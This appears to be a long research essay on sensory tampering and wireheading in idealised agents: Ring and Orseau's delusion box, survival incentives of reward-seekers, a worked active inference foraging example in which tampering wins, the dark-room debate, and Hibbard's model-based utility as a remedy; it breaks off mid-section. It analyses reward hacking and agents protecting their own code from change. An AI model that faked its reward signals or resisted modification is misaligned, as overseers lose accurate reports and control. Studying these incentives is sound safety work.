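
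This makes the deluded reward-seeker more active than one might expect. To survive, it must know what threatens it, and it can find out because it alters only the reward it observes and leaves its other observations unchanged. In the special case, it even receives information about the true reward, which no longer matters to it.

Using the box is harder for the goal-seeker and the predictor, because they have to blind themselves to do it. A goal-seeker might first look for a safe state and then switch the box on. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might instead pursue its goal in the world, unless doing so is dangerous enough to make the box more attractive. A predictor needs information about the world to live longer, but taking in that information means making prediction errors, which it wants to avoid.

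The knowledge-seeker also tries to preserve its code, because a simpleton learns nothing, but it doesn't become a survival agent. The reward-seeker gets its full reward at every step just by staying intact, whereas the knowledge-seeker must also find something it doesn't know.

A pure survival agent can stop learning. In one of the paper's examples, whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the environment later becomes harmless.

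The survival result depends on how the rewards are scaled. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, model death as the end of all observations and prove that, for an agent like AIXI, this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If every reward is negative, death is the best outcome and the agent seeks it. Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, and their simpleton receives 0, the minimum. If the rewards ran from −1 to 0 and the simpleton still received 0, the box could not give the agent a higher reward than that, so the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

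Martin and colleagues also argue that a learning agent may misjudge the danger because it can observe only its own survival. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal probability to two worlds that are identical except that one is safe and the other carries a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. If it is still alive after 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11 per cent, because the chance of surviving that long there is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of death on the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk, though it may still expect death from actions it has not taken.

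### How strong is the argument?

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard agrees that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs, although they look formal. The argument about the reward-seeker is the most rigorous because it needs only the inequality above. The arguments about knowledge-seeking and survival are less rigorous because they concern optimal agents that already know their world. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly in the end, but don't prove it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, were still working to formalise and prove the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as an agent embedded in its world.

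The expectation that learning agents will catch up with optimal ones is now doubtful. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior, so its performance need not approach the best possible. An agent with a delusion box doesn't know at first that its actions can program anything. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for $p$ to be as high as their argument requires, but a reward-seeker that stops exploring early might never reach that value. Exploring more can be dangerous, however. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) shows that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it eventually behaves near-optimally in every computable world will, with probability 1,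 end up destroyed or incapacitated.

No computer could run these agents exactly, since they consider every possible program. Ring and Orseau accept this because only uncomputable agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of computable ones. Leike and Hutter show that, for both AIXI and knowledge-seekers with a finite horizon, a computer can in principle approach a near-optimal version by running for longer and longer, although there is no way to tell how close it has come.

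The reward-seeker's inequality applies without this machinery to any agent that assigns a probability to the box, compares expected rewards and picks the option with the larger one, however simple its model is. But a simple agent's model may not include the box at all. An agent that has never represented the possibility of changing its own observations has no value of $p$ to compare with the threshold.

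## Would an active inference agent that prefers observations tamper with its senses?

An active inference agent whose preferences are over its sensor's readings will often alter the sensor if it can and if it knows what the alteration would do. A small example shows why, using numbers calculated from the formula for $G_o$ with made-up probabilities.

### The foraging example

An agent is either fed or hungry. Its sensor reads "full" or "empty", and a working sensor is right 90 per cent of the time. The agent prefers to read "full" with probability 0.95 and "empty" with probability 0.05. It plans one step ahead and has two policies:

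- Foraging leaves the agent fed with probability 0.8, and the sensor keeps working.
- Tampering makes the sensor read "full" for that step, whatever is in the stomach. It brings no food, so the agent is fed with probability 0.1.

The agent's model includes a hidden sensor state, which is either working or altered. When the sensor is working, the 90 per cent likelihood applies. When it has been altered, the reading is "full" with probability 1, whatever the state of the stomach.

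A foraging agent expects to read "full" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Its risk is 0.74 ln(0.74/0.95) + 0.26 ln(0.26/0.05) = 0.244 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Its ambiguity is the entropy of a sensor that is right 90% of the time, which is 0.325 nats. A tampering agent is certain to read "full", so its risk is ln(1/0.95) = 0.051 nats and its ambiguity is zero.

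| | Forage | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being fed | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of reading "full" | 0.74 | 1 |
| Risk over observations | 0.244 | 0.051 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.248 | 0 |
| Expected log preference | −0.817 | −0.051 |
| Expected free energy | 0.569 | 0.051 |

Tampering has the lower score, so the agent favours it. How often it tampers depends on how it turns scores into choices. If it picks policies with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$, it tampers about 63 per cent of the time. Da Costa and colleagues describe a version that multiplies $G$ by a precision parameter, and with a precision of 4 the figure rises to 89 per cent. In their basic scheme, the agent takes the most probable action, so here it always tampers.

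The agent's model correctly predicts that it will probably go hungry, but as with the stuck sensor in the 0.6/0.4 example, the state of the world has no effect on the score for tampering. If the agent did nothing and left the sensor working, it would have the same 0.1 chance of being fed and a score of 2.32, so the whole improvement comes from the change to the sensor.

Better foraging would not help either. Even if foraging always succeeded, the agent's imperfect sensor would still read "empty" 10 per cent of the time, and the agent's score would be 0.346.

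The January 2026 LessWrong post *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* discusses this problem using Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Clippy has access only to its own internal states, so it might represent its goal as observing a world full of paperclips. The post's question is what stops Clippy from connecting its sensors to an easy-to-run simulator that produces an endless stream of fictional paperclips. The stuck sensor is a very simple simulator of this kind, and with a preference of 0.95, nothing in the agent's score stops the agent from using it. The post suggests that agents are protected by being inconsistent about what they want.

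### How much honesty does curiosity buy?

One term in the score does favour foraging, by 0.248 nats, because a forager can learn about its stomach from its reading. A tamperer's reading would be "full" whatever the state of its stomach, so it provides no information.

Let $p$ be the preferred probability of reading "full". The difference between the two scores is then

$$G_o(\text{forage}) - G_o(\text{tamper}) = 0.26\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - 0.248$$

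The forager reads "empty" 26 per cent of the time, and each of those readings carries a penalty equal to the logarithm of the preference odds. It forages as long as the average penalty is smaller than the value of the information. The two are equal at odds of about 2.6 to 1, or a preference of about 0.72.

| Preference for "full" | Score for foraging | Score for tampering | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
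| 0.60 | 0.368 | 0.511 | Forage |
| 0.72 | 0.326 | 0.329 | Almost equal |
| 0.80 | 0.336 | 0.223 | Tamper |
| 0.95 | 0.569 | 0.051 | Tamper |
| 0.99 | 0.957 | 0.010 | Tamper |

Without the information term, which represents curiosity, the agent would tamper at any preference above 0.5. The term raises this threshold to 0.72. Above that, the agent still tampers, because the term's value is fixed while the penalty for unwanted readings grows with the strength of the preference.

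Changing the odds of finding food barely raises the threshold. With a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.72 is close to the highest value possible:

| Chance that foraging succeeds | Preference above which the agent tampers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

When a meal is certain, as in the last row, the reading gives the agent no new information, so the agent loses its only reason not to tamper. An agent that has become very good at feeding itself therefore has more reason to tamper than one that succeeds four times in five.

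Sensor quality matters more. If foraging succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the threshold is 0.60 for a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time and 0.92 for a perfect one. A noisy sensor makes the honest policy look worse because it sometimes reads "empty" after a meal and because each reading carries less information.

Many models have preferences well above 0.72. The rat in the three-armed maze preferred reward to punishment at odds of roughly 55 to 1, whereas this agent's choice changes at 2.6 to 1. The comparison is rough because the maze had other outcomes too. Torresan and colleagues distinguish soft preferences, which spread probability over several outcomes, from hard ones, which put nearly all of it on one. They note that grid-world simulations have often used both.

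Their experiment shows why a modeller might choose hard preferences. With intermediate goals, every agent with hard preferences reached the final goal from episode 8 onwards, while agents with soft preferences took longer and still failed occasionally after learning the task. Without intermediate goals, agents did marginally better with soft preferences. Sharpening the preferences was safe in that grid world because agents could not tamper with their senses. In the foraging example, the same change causes an agent that did not tamper to start doing so.

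### The scientist and the crooked scientist

Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, compare the two parts of the score to two kinds of scientist. Information gain fits the old metaphor of the brain as a scientist, which runs experiments to test its hypotheses. The preference term fits a "crooked scientist" (a phrase they credit to Bruineberg and colleagues) who designs experiments so that the results confirm what he already believes.

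The crooked scientist comparison is about choosing which experiments to run, not about tampering. An agent makes this kind of choice when it goes where food is likely. Foraging is crooked only in the harmless sense that the agent acts to make its expectation of fullness come true. Tampering is worse because the agent falsifies the instrument. The score treats foraging and tampering alike because it contains only the readings and what the agent can learn from them.

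Parr and Friston also equate the preference with the evidence for the agent's model, meaning the probability that the model gives to the observations. Champion and colleagues quote this passage and object that the two are different distributions. The foraging example supports their objection, because the agent's model gives "full" a probability of 0.74 after foraging, while its preference gives it 0.95. Treating the two as the same makes a stuck sensor seem to provide evidence for the agent's model of itself as a well-fed creature, whereas if they are kept separate, the sensor provides a preferred reading but no evidence.

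The two terms also correspond to two of the agents that Ring and Orseau gave access to the delusion box. The expected log preference corresponds to the goal-seeker's utility, but the goal-seeker and the foraging agent tamper for different reasons. The goal-seeker uses the box because it is quicker than reaching the goal without it. The foraging agent can read "full" in one step with or without tampering, and it tampers because the altered sensor is more likely to give that reading.

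Ring and Orseau's agents also had to consider whether a box existed. Similarly, this agent has to consider how likely tampering is to work. If tampering fails, the sensor keeps working and the agent is probably hungry. With a preference of 0.95, the agent tampers if it thinks the probability of success is above about 0.58.

If the agent's preference is 0.5 for each reading, only information gain separates the policies, and foraging wins by the full 0.248. Like the knowledge-seeker, the agent then has no lasting use for a device whose output it already knows.

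The agent may still try the device once. Da Costa and colleagues show that expected free energy can include information about the model's own parameters, which they call novelty, as well as information about hidden states. Suppose the agent thinks the altered sensor is equally likely to stick at "full" or at "empty". One attempt would tell it which, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An agent with a preference of 0.6 for reading "full" would then score tampering at 0.020 and foraging at 0.368. Since it picks the lower score, it would tamper once to find out, then go back to foraging. An agent with a preference of 0.95 would score tampering at 0.830 and foraging at 0.569, so it would keep foraging to avoid the risk of reading "empty". If the sensor does stick at "full", this agent might never find out, even though it would tamper constantly if it knew.

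### Does matching a distribution help?

The tampering agent always observes "full", although it prefers to do so only 95 per cent of the time. One might therefore expect an agent that tries to match a distribution, rather than maximise how often it gets the best outcome, to hold back from tampering.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, compare an "evidence objective", which maximises the expected log preference, with a "divergence objective", which minimises the divergence between forecast and preference. In a numerical illustration where the desired distribution had two peaks, the evidence objective concentrated the whole forecast in a sharp spike at the highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

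They suggest that the second aim explains a habit called probability matching. When one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the worse option about 10 per cent of the time, even though always choosing the better one would pay more.

Expected free energy with preferences over observations lies between the two aims, and so does its threshold for tampering:

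| What the agent does | What it credits to foraging | Preference above which it tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected log preference | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Minimises expected free energy | Information gain, 0.248 | 0.72 |
| Minimises risk over observations only | Entropy of the readings, 0.573 | 0.90 |

The entropy of the readings is the sum of the information gain (0.248) and the ambiguity (0.325). A pure matcher's objective rewards the forager for varied readings, whether the variety comes from the world or from sensor noise. Expected free energy adds a penalty equal to the ambiguity, which cancels the reward for noise and leaves only the reward for information gain.

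At a preference of 0.95 for "full", even a pure matcher tampers, because its risk is 0.051 if it tampers and 0.244 if it doesn't. If it could choose how often to tamper over many occasions, it would do so on about 81 per cent of them, because it would then observe "full" 95 per cent of the time, matching its preference.

A minimiser of expected free energy would rather fix its sensor at "full" than have it read "full" only as often as it prefers. If it set the sensor to read "full" at random 95 per cent of the time, the forecast would match its preference exactly and the risk would be zero, but the random readings would have an ambiguity of 0.199. A constant "full" has an expected free energy of 0.051, so the agent chooses that. With nothing to learn, the agent only maximises its expected log preference. Millidge and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. They predict that as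 an agent learns a deterministic world and its information gain runs out, its expected free energy will converge on the evidence objective.

Sharper preferences have a similar effect. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) adds a factor $\beta$ to the softmax that turns rewards into preferences, which sets how sharply the agent prefers better outcomes. The paper proves that as $\beta$ grows without limit, the policy with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward. The theorem concerns preferences over states, but the foraging example behaves the same way with preferences over readings. If "full" is worth 1 and "empty" 0, the agent tampers once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.95. A preferred probability of 0.95 for "full" corresponds to a $\beta$ of 2.9. When $\beta$ is very large, the agent seeks only reward, which it gets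 from the reading "full".

### What has to be true for the agent to tamper

An agent can tamper with its senses only if tampering is among the policies it can choose. Friston and colleagues point out that in most applications of active inference the modeller has to list the allowable policies in advance. An agent whose list contains only ways of foraging cannot tamper, even if it would prefer the observations from a stuck sensor. This protection weakens when the agent can combine basic actions freely. In the grid world of *AIXIjs*, the agent tampers by walking onto a particular tile, so the modeller would have to know which tile to forbid.

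A modeller could also keep tampering among the possible policies but make it improbable from the start. Parr and Friston's model allows this with a fixed bias towards some policies that doesn't depend on their expected results. In the one-step example, a bias of more than 1.7 to 1 in favour of foraging would make it the more likely choice. But the advantage of tampering grows with each step, so a ten-step plan would need a bias of about 177 to 1.

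For the agent to choose tampering, its model also has to represent what tampering does to its sensor. If the model has no sensor state, the agent applies the ordinary likelihood to both policies. It then expects to be hungry after tampering and to read "empty" 82 per cent of the time, so it scores tampering at 2.32 and forages.

Leaving the sensor state out of the model is weak protection for an agent that learns. Torresan and colleagues' agents had a fixed likelihood and learned from experience how their actions changed the state. Suppose a foraging agent of this kind tampers by accident, as it would about 15 per cent of the time if it chose policies in proportion to $\exp(-G)$. Each time it tampers, it reads "full". Its model doesn't include altered sensors, so it can only infer that tampering feeds it. Once it is convinced of that, $G$ is 0.346 for tampering and 0.569 for foraging. From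 then on it prefers to tamper and believes that it is eating, whereas an agent that models its sensor state would know that it is still hungry.

### Looking further ahead

Planning over more steps does not by itself discourage tampering. The standard scheme adds up the scores of future steps, and lower totals are better. Over ten steps, foraging scores 5.7 and tampering scores 0.5. Better planning may even help the agent tamper. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, with sharp preferences, the standard scheme is guaranteed to find reward-maximising actions only when planning one step ahead, whereas the recursive scheme of Friston and colleagues finds them over any finite number of steps. If the agent needs several steps to reach the sensor, the recursive planner is more likely to get there.

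The recursive planner also considers what it will believe after each observation and what it will then do. A rat uses its senses this way when it checks a cue before choosing an arm of a maze. An agent that tampers with its sense of hunger no longer knows when it is hungry, so it cannot decide when to look for food. But if every later step is scored only by a reading the agent controls, being unable to decide does not lower its score.

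Blindness counts against tampering when it leads to an observation that the agent cannot fake. Suppose a hungry agent has some chance of starving between one step and the next, and that its model gives a dead agent the reading "empty", which tampering can no longer change. Suppose also that the chance of being fed at each step is 0.8 for a forager and 0.1 for a tamperer. Over two steps, foraging has the better total score only if a hungry agent's chance of starving is above about 70 per cent. Over ten steps, the threshold falls to about 14 per cent, because above it the tamperer is very likely to die early and read "empty" for the rest of the plan. An agent that looks far enough ahead can therefore have a reason not to tamper, even if it doesn't care about food itself.

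How much information the agent loses by tampering depends on its senses. Many models have several kinds of observation, so an agent might hold its hunger reading at "full" and still see its surroundings. It would then be like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which overwrites its reward but keeps the rest of its information. Such an agent could eat just often enough to stay alive and keep the reading at "full" the rest of the time.

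Risk measures the mismatch between predicted and preferred observations, so an agent that prefers to read "full" 95 per cent of the time has zero risk at any step where its sensor is stuck on "full" and it has a 5 per cent chance of being dead. That chance of death fits its preferences better than no chance of death would.

One commenter on the LessWrong post says people cheat their own goals all the time, and the real puzzle is why they don't do it to the point of death. In the foraging example, the agent stops short of that only if its model predicts that death ends the good readings. If the model predicts that the stuck sensor will keep reading "full" after the agent dies, tampering scores 0.051 at every step again, and the agent starves.

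## Do fixed bodily expectations answer the worry?

Defenders of active inference hold that evolution has given living creatures firm expectations about their own bodies, such as a stable temperature and enough blood sugar. A creature acts to fulfil these expectations, and so looks after itself. Defenders developed this answer for a different objection, the dark-room problem, and it only partly carries over to sensory tampering.

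### The dark room

Active inference grew out of the free-energy principle, Friston's proposal that living things persist by avoiding surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability a creature's model assigns to a signal, whether or not the creature feels surprised. Critics objected that a creature seeking only to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen.

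Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that the critics confuse two quantities. One is the entropy of the signals, which depends only on how varied they are. The other is their average surprise, which also depends on what the creature expects:

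$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_o Q(o)\ln Q(o) \qquad\qquad \text{average surprise} = -\sum_o Q(o)\ln P^*(o)$$

Suppose a creature expects to see light 90 per cent of the time and darkness 10 per cent of the time. With these made-up numbers, four situations compare as follows:

| | Time it sees light | Entropy | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0% | 0 | 2.303 |
| Outdoors | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
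| Delusion box that imitates the outdoors | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Delusion box that always shows light | 100% | 0 | 0.105 |

The dark room has the least varied signals but by far the highest surprise, so the creature leaves. Friston adds that some animals have evolved to live in caves, so they expect darkness and stay in it.

The last two rows show why this reply fails against the delusion box, which can supply the varied scene the creature expects, or an even less surprising one.

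If the reply also supposed that creatures expect not to tamper with their senses, that expectation would have to concern a hidden state, the condition of their senses, so it would no longer be a preference over observations. A creature in a dark room can see that it is dark, but a creature in a good delusion box sees nothing unusual. The closest preference over observations would be an expectation never to see itself reaching for the device. Suppose the agent from the foraging example gives that sight a probability of 1 in 1,000. Seeing it would produce a surprise of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, once. If that one act fixed its sensor for good, the agent would gain 0.518 nats at every step compared with foraging, which would offset the surprise within 14 steps.

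In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues argue that dark rooms are also worth avoiding because they offer no precise information and are therefore ambiguous. This holds only if the eye's signal in the dark is noisy. A reliably black signal is unambiguous, and so is the signal from a sensor stuck on "full".

### Predicting hunger and doing something about it

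According to *The Problems with Prediction*, a philosophical paper on the dark room, defenders invite a charge of triviality when they explain rich behaviour by adding deep, evolved expectations. Sun and Firestone (2020) make this charge in *The Dark Room Problem*, where they doubt that people really predict how long they will linger in dark rooms. If people do, and a theorist may add a new self-prediction for every behaviour, then no behaviour could count against the theory. The theorist could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Tampering raises the same problem, since adding "I don't use delusion boxes" to a creature's expectations doesn't explain why it avoids them.

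Sun and Firestone argue that hunger wouldn't necessarily drive a person out of a dark room because, as the philosopher Colin Klein points out, one can predict one's growing hunger without being moved to eat. When a prediction and a signal disagree, a creature can either act to make the prediction true or revise the prediction, and revising is often easier. The defenders therefore need some predictions that the creature cannot revise. Sun and Firestone doubt that even "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is one of them, since people go without water when they are fasting or know that the water is unsafe.

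Tampering is a third way to remove the disagreement between prediction and observation, and making the prediction unrevisable doesn't prevent it. The foraging agent's preference for reading "full" is already fixed, so the agent can't learn to expect hunger. It has to either fill its stomach or alter its sensor, and altering the sensor scores better.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that a creature's predictions have to be optimistic. A creature may go on expecting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine, which keeps it looking for food. Some bodily expectations are innate and held with such high precision, or confidence, that contrary evidence barely changes them. Other expectations gain precision through habit or social learning. A hunger striker's convictions, for example, can temporarily outweigh the body's expectations.

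High precision keeps a creature searching during a famine, but it also makes tampering more attractive, because it corresponds roughly to a sharper preference, which turned the foraging agent into a tamperer. In an example from *Controlled Optimism* that resembles tampering, a confident expectation of relief can reduce pain without treating the injury, and its effects reach the spinal cord.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) relies on curiosity instead. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period values information, so it will leave a dark room to explore even if this temporarily increases its surprise. Curiosity also gives the agent a reason to avoid a stuck sensor, but in the foraging example it was too weak to outweigh a strong preference for "full".

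Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), answer both replies. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Every bodily expectation would come true there, but they doubt anyone would stay. This problem differs from tampering because the person in the room really is nourished and warm, so preferences over the body's actual condition would be satisfied too. The example suggests that people want more than a healthy body. It doesn't show whether they want a healthy body or the feeling of one.

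Their other objection is that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the appeal to optimism brings desire back into a theory meant to replace it. Someone who makes the pessimistic prediction that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people simply acted to make their predictions come true, that person would try to drink more.

The equations for expected free energy avoid this difficulty by separating the forecast, $Q$, from the preference, $P^*$. The tampering agent forecasts that it will probably be hungry, but it doesn't prefer to be. However, $P^*$ then functions as a desire, and the instruction to avoid surprise doesn't determine whether that desire is to be fed or to get a reading of "full".

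### What natural selection can explain

In the 2012 conversation, Thornton uses imaginary robots that film football matches to show how much depends on what a creature assigns probabilities to. All the robots minimise surprise. One calculates the probability of each pixel from its neighbours and finds plain patches of colour improbable, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, which gives it the least surprising image it can get. Another assigns probabilities to events in the world, including the rules of football. When a pink blob appears in its image, it infers that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. A picture of tartan taped over the lens would suit the first robot as well as the flag does, but it wouldn't lead the second to infer that the elephant had gone.

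Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. Clark objects that this requires specifying an environment and a period to average over. The period matters for tampering, because a creature with a stuck sensor has very little surprise until it starves. By Friston's measure, a creature that keeps its sensations orderly only briefly has higher average surprise, so the tamperer does badly. But evolution selects on average surprise over whole lives, whereas the agent's own score may leave out starvation.

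Natural selection can therefore act against tampering even when the creature's own score doesn't penalize it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of expectations that creatures may acquire through natural selection. Suppose the forager and the tamperer from the previous section each have a 10 per cent chance of starving at any step when they are hungry. The forager is hungry 20 per cent of the time and has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 steps. The tamperer is hungry 90 per cent of the time and has less than a 1 per cent chance. Creatures whose preferred signals were easy to fake would soon die out, leaving those whose preferred signals were hard to fake. The internal sense of body temperature is a plausible example of such a signal, because for most of evolutionary history an animal had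 almost no way to feel warm inside without being warm.

This explains why animals might do well with preferences over observations alone, but it doesn't show that evolution gave them preferences over states. Where nothing can fake the signal, a creature that wants to feel fed and one that wants to be fed will behave in much the same way and leave about as many offspring, so selection will barely favour one over the other. The difference appears when the environment changes and offers an easy way to produce the signal, as refined drugs do, but by then the preferences are already in place.

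Bodily signals that are hard to fake may still be possible to fake. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested how much a penalty for tampering matters, using reinforcement learning agents rather than active inference agents. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs that grew over time, and they received extra reward for relieving them. This extra reward equaled the amount by which the needs fell, so its total could never exceed their starting level of 0.75. Reaching the goal quickly earned almost 1.

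Even with this modest, satiable reward, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs when Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs to zero, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The best policies Metoyer found used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, so the reward did not favour abandoning the task. The learning process failed to find those policies. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, the agents solved the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they solved it in only 3 of 20. In the foraging example, the agent would prefer to forage only if the penalty for tampering exceeded 0.518 nats each time.

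Artificial agents don't have an evolutionary history to make their preferences hard to fake. Torresan and colleagues note that a modeller generally has to specify an active inference agent's preferences in advance, because the agent can't learn what it should do. A designer could imitate selection by testing many agents in environments where tampering is possible and keeping the ones that don't tamper. This would remove only the agents that use the tampering methods available in the tests.

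### Preferences in the physics

In the physics formulation of the free-energy principle, the preferences concern the world outside the agent. This formulation starts from a lasting system, such as an animal in its surroundings, that tends to return to certain states after a disturbance. The system's steady-state density is the long-run probability of finding it in each state. Da Costa and colleagues identify this density with the agent's preferences.

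Friston and colleagues apply the idea to paths, which are sequences of states over time. Their expected free energy has the form of $G_s$, except that its risk compares the predicted paths of the external world with $P(\eta)$, the probability density over those paths. They note that researchers often call $P(\eta)$ the agent's "prior preferences". *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same form for any agent that responds deterministically to its environment. The observation form is again only a lower bound. If food is part of the external world, a stuck sensor doesn't help bring about the preferred paths.

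$P(\eta)$ describes what the system tends to do, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of preferences over states. Friston and colleagues write that the principle starts from the fact that things exist and describes what they must then do. A creature that tampers with its hunger signal and eats just enough to survive also exists, and its steady-state density includes the tampering. By this definition, tampering is one of its preferences. The physics excludes only creatures that don't last, so it gives no grounds for calling the tampering a mistake.

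The physics also leaves out the agent's model. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* warns against confusing external states with the agent's mental representations of them, and considers only the external states. A simulated agent can plan only with its representations, so to give it the preferences that the physics describes, a modeller needs a model in which the agent can represent being fed separately from a reading of "full". The location of the agent's boundary matters too. If the boundary is the skin, the contents of the stomach aren't external, and a preference over external states applies to them only indirectly.

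Applied work usually returns to defining preferences over observations. Da Costa and colleagues present active inference both as a principle that follows from assumptions about living systems and as a process theory, a hypothesis about how brains carry it out. Their model of the agent gives higher probability to preferred sensations, although they have also defined preferences through a density over the system's states. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) likewise defines preferences over sensor states, but mentions that preferences over hidden states can be convenient when the modeller already knows part of the environment's structure.

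Mazzaglia and colleagues give a practical reason for defining preferences over observations. This requires only snapshots of the environment in the right condition, while defining preferences over states requires the modeller to know both the model and the preferred states in advance. As a compromise, they mention that the agent can infer its preferred states from a set of preferred observations. The agent then has preferences over states, but it can't distinguish two states that look alike in the snapshots, such as a stomach full of food and one full of water.

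### Slow preferences and conflicting ones

In many versions of the theory, the agent's model has layers, each of which predicts the activity of the one below and corrects itself when the prediction fails. The upper layers represent more general features of the world and change more slowly. In a discussion of the LessWrong post about Clippy, one commenter suggested that the slow upper layers act more like preferences and the fast layers near the senses more like beliefs. On this view, the expectations that keep a creature alive are fixed, but its preferences about how to meet them can change.

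Keeping the deep layers fixed stops experience from changing the agent's preferences in harmful ways. Suppose the foraging agent learned its preference from experience, as some models in Mazzaglia and colleagues' survey do, and started with the equivalent of 20 past readings, 19 of them "full". After 20 "empty" readings in a famine, its preference for "full" would fall from 95 to 48 per cent, and it would have little reason to search for food. After 20 readings from a sensor stuck on "full", the preference would rise to 97.5 per cent, and the advantage of tampering would grow from 0.518 to about 0.70 nats.

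Depth can also help if the deep preference is about being fed, because the agent then has to use the layers below to infer whether it has been fed. But if no layer represents the possibility that the sensor is stuck, the agent treats the reading "full" as ordinary evidence of a meal, and the deep preference is satisfied as easily as the shallow one.

The post's author thinks that evolved, fixed preferences can't be the whole explanation, because people are often unsure what they want, and proposes that this uncertainty itself protects them. In the post's example, Alice wants to be successful. She plans to apply to a university that will certainly accept her instead of a more prestigious one, because a rejection would make her feel less successful. But she also wants her friend to think her successful, and feels guilty about not trying. The guilt may lead her to apply to the prestigious university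 after all, which makes real success more likely. The author suggests modelling this as an agent that draws one of several sets of preferences at random each time it acts, in case its favourite set is a bad one.

The foraging example shows how much this might help. Suppose the agent acts half of the time on its preference for reading "full", and otherwise on a preference that tampering can't satisfy, such as hearing from a friend that it looks well fed. It would tamper on half of the steps and forage on the rest, so it would be fed 45 per cent of the time. An agent that always tampers would be fed 10 per cent of the time, and one that always forages 80 per cent.

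The protection depends on the second preference being harder to satisfy with fake signals than the first. Alice's second goal is to perceive that her friend thinks well of her, which is also an observation, so a device that rewrote everything she saw and heard could satisfy both goals in turn. Having several conflicting preferences makes tampering harder because the agent has to fake more signals. The proposal therefore works for the same reason as the argument from natural selection.

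Competition between preferences could also create new ways to cheat. The author compares competing preferences to parts of a mind that each try to seem useful, and admits that one part might gain influence by exaggerating. For example, the part that calculates a quantity the agent wants to be high might do best by overestimating it. The author leaves formalising the proposal for later and gives no model or simulation of it.

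The commenter who described the slow, deep layers objected that active inference never treated all preferences as fixed. Another commenter argued that people avoid deceiving themselves because they care about the real thing, and suggested that they value keeping their noisy internal measures close to the external states those measures represent. An agent with this preference would have a reason to leave its sensor alone even if it had only one goal and never doubted it. But the agent cannot directly observe how closely its readings match the world, so it could value that match only through its model of the world.

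## How can valuing the modelled world remove the incentive?

People often value things they can't currently perceive. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting and so reasonably happy. He values their happiness as represented in his mental model of the house, and his observations, including the silence, matter only as evidence for that model. A device that showed him pictures of happy dogs would not satisfy him, and it might stop him noticing that one of them was ill. A film on television also replaces what he sees, but he knows that films are make-believe, so they change his model of a fictional world and not of the real one.

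Hibbard proposes building artificial agents that work this way. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the model's internal states. He calls this a model-based utility function.

Hibbard's proposal is about utility functions, but it applies to preference distributions too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that any bounded utility on observations is the logarithm of a preference distribution, up to an additive constant. The expected log preference in $G_o$ is therefore an expected utility over observations, the kind of goal Hibbard wants to replace.

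### From a history to a model to a utility

Let $h$ be the agent's history, the full record of its actions and observations. The agent considers many programs $q$, each a possible model of the environment, and picks the most probable one:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

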